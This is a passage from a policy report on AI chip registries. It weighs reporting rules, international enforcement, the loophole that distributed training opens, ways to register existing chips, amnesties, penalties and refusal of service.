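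A registry would require reports, not licences, but Convergence Analysis acknowledges that having one would make it easier to impose restrictions later, such as limits on how much computing power a company may have. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, reviewing the controls periodically and adding procedural safeguards. They would also reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance. These safeguards would be more convincing in a statute than in agency policy, which a later administration could change more easily. Congress could also forbid BIS to use the register for other purposes, or make the law expire unless Congress renewed it.

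American law has less influence over a sale between two foreign companies. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring them to report one to the United States. It suggests expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers and future AI chips. The group expects allies to object to this as surveillance. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the November rule's licence requirement for five countries. The requirement gives BIS more influence over foreign sales but doesn't create a general register.

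An international agreement might cause less resentment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes restricting the most advanced chips to participating countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regional groups could coordinate inspections and make penalties consistent, so a Malaysian company might deal with a neighbouring country's inspectors instead of American ones. Losing access to future chips would seriously threaten a growing cloud company, but not a smuggler who already has enough chips.

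Some buyers might avoid registration by choosing other suppliers, such as Huawei. Grunewald and Fist report that, of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. This suggests that developers strongly preferred American chips even when export controls made them difficult to get. But their preference could change as Chinese chips improve, and registering only American chips would give buyers another reason to switch. A worldwide registry would remove that incentive, though China would have to take part.

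### What if developers don't need a large cluster?

A registry limited to large clusters would have a gap if developers could train an advanced model on many small ones. In 2023 Asterisk wrote that training a state-of-the-art model on widely scattered machines was impossible, and that if it became practical, intelligence agencies could probably detect the large number of people or amount of hardware involved.

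*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper, finds that distributed training is now much more feasible. Its simulation, based on published experiments, suggests that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute without using any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. This would usually cost considerably more than using one large data centre, so a developer would have little reason to do it except to avoid regulation. The largest published distributed run used only about a hundredth of the computing power that the paper considers feasible, so the estimates for larger runs are uncertain.

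These findings weaken the case for registering clusters but strengthen the case for registering chips. Distributed training is less efficient, so a developer needs more chips in total, and a chip registry would list them wherever they were. The paper rates a chip registry with location verification as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against governments, with a low burden on everyone else. It doesn't separately rate a registry without location verification.

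The paper also proposes a memory limit, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A cluster would have to register if it exceeded 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. With 80 gigabytes per H100, the memory limit would be

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB.

In one of the paper's scenarios, this raises the cost of evasion by about half.

Developers can combine different kinds of chips in one training run, so they could supplement a modest number of registered chips with older, unregistered ones. The registry would then underestimate their computing power. Many existing chips also lack the features needed for location verification, and the paper predicts that this gap will last as long as those chips remain useful.

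Waiting for old chips to wear out could take years. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year after a registry begins, makers register every new chip, and nobody retires or registers the old ones. After three years, only an eighth of the total would be unregistered, but that would still be as much computing power as the world had when the registry began. A secret training run would need only a small fraction of it.

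### How to bring in existing chips

A government could start by requiring registration of new chips and give owners of existing chips a deadline to register them. It could also require owners to register any older chip before selling it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with a registry of the most advanced chips, then adding custody records and random audits, and only later requiring security features in the hardware.

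Researchers have proposed some of the tools for enforcing registration, while others are inferences from registries and reporting rules outside AI.

| Measure | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| Listing the existing stock | Proposed in the draft treaty on superintelligence |
| Investigating owners who don't produce a chip | Proposed by CNAS |
| Temporarily barring those owners from buying more | Proposed by CNAS |
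| Fines, criminal penalties and confiscation | Proposed by Asterisk for training runs that break the rules, and extended here to failure to register |
| Liability for missing chips | Proposed for the last known holder in several registry plans |
| Amnesty for late registration | Inferred from firearms registration |
| Refusing service to unregistered chips | Inferred from phone registration |
| Making it illegal to split holdings to avoid a threshold | Inferred from bank reporting rules |

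American gun registration shows why an amnesty might be necessary. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a man could refuse to register an illegal gun because doing so would incriminate him. Congress then changed the law so that prosecutors couldn't use a registration as evidence of the owner's earlier offences, and provided a 30-day amnesty. American companies can't claim the right against self-incrimination, so few chip owners could rely on *Haynes*. But a company that expected registration to lead to prosecution would still have a good reason not to register.

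An amnesty for chips could excuse late registration and missing papers without excusing theft or smuggling. It would help, for example, a university that bought 40 used accelerators from a dealer who kept no records. Smugglers might also use it to make diverted chips look legitimate, which is another reason to mark entries made under the amnesty as lacking earlier records. The amnesty should cover only chips made before the government announced it, because dealers could otherwise keep buying unregistered chips until it ended.

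Penalties have to account for the chance that nobody will notice an offence. Suppose a dealer can make an extra $10 million by selling 1,000 chips without reporting the sale, and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the fine is above $40 million. Fines of that size are already possible for smuggling. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties above $200 million, more than BIS's annual budget of $191 million. An honest mistake in a serial number should lead to a correction rather than a fine, or companies may be afraid to report their errors.

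Confiscating the chips might punish an honest buyer, because the dealer would already have been paid. Larger fines would also achieve little if BIS couldn't investigate. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of about $55 million.

Refusing service to unregistered chips would press owners to register without officials having to find them first. Turkey does something similar with phones bought abroad, which lose access to its mobile networks if the owner doesn't register them in time. Chip makers could ask for a registry entry before repairing a chip under warranty or providing new software features. This would probably persuade lawful owners who had been putting off registration, but not smugglers' customers, who are unlikely to expect official repairs. Unregistered AI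 chips could also keep running, since they don't need a mobile network or a warranty to work. Makers should still provide security updates to everyone, because withholding them over a registration dispute could expose a data centre's customers to hackers.
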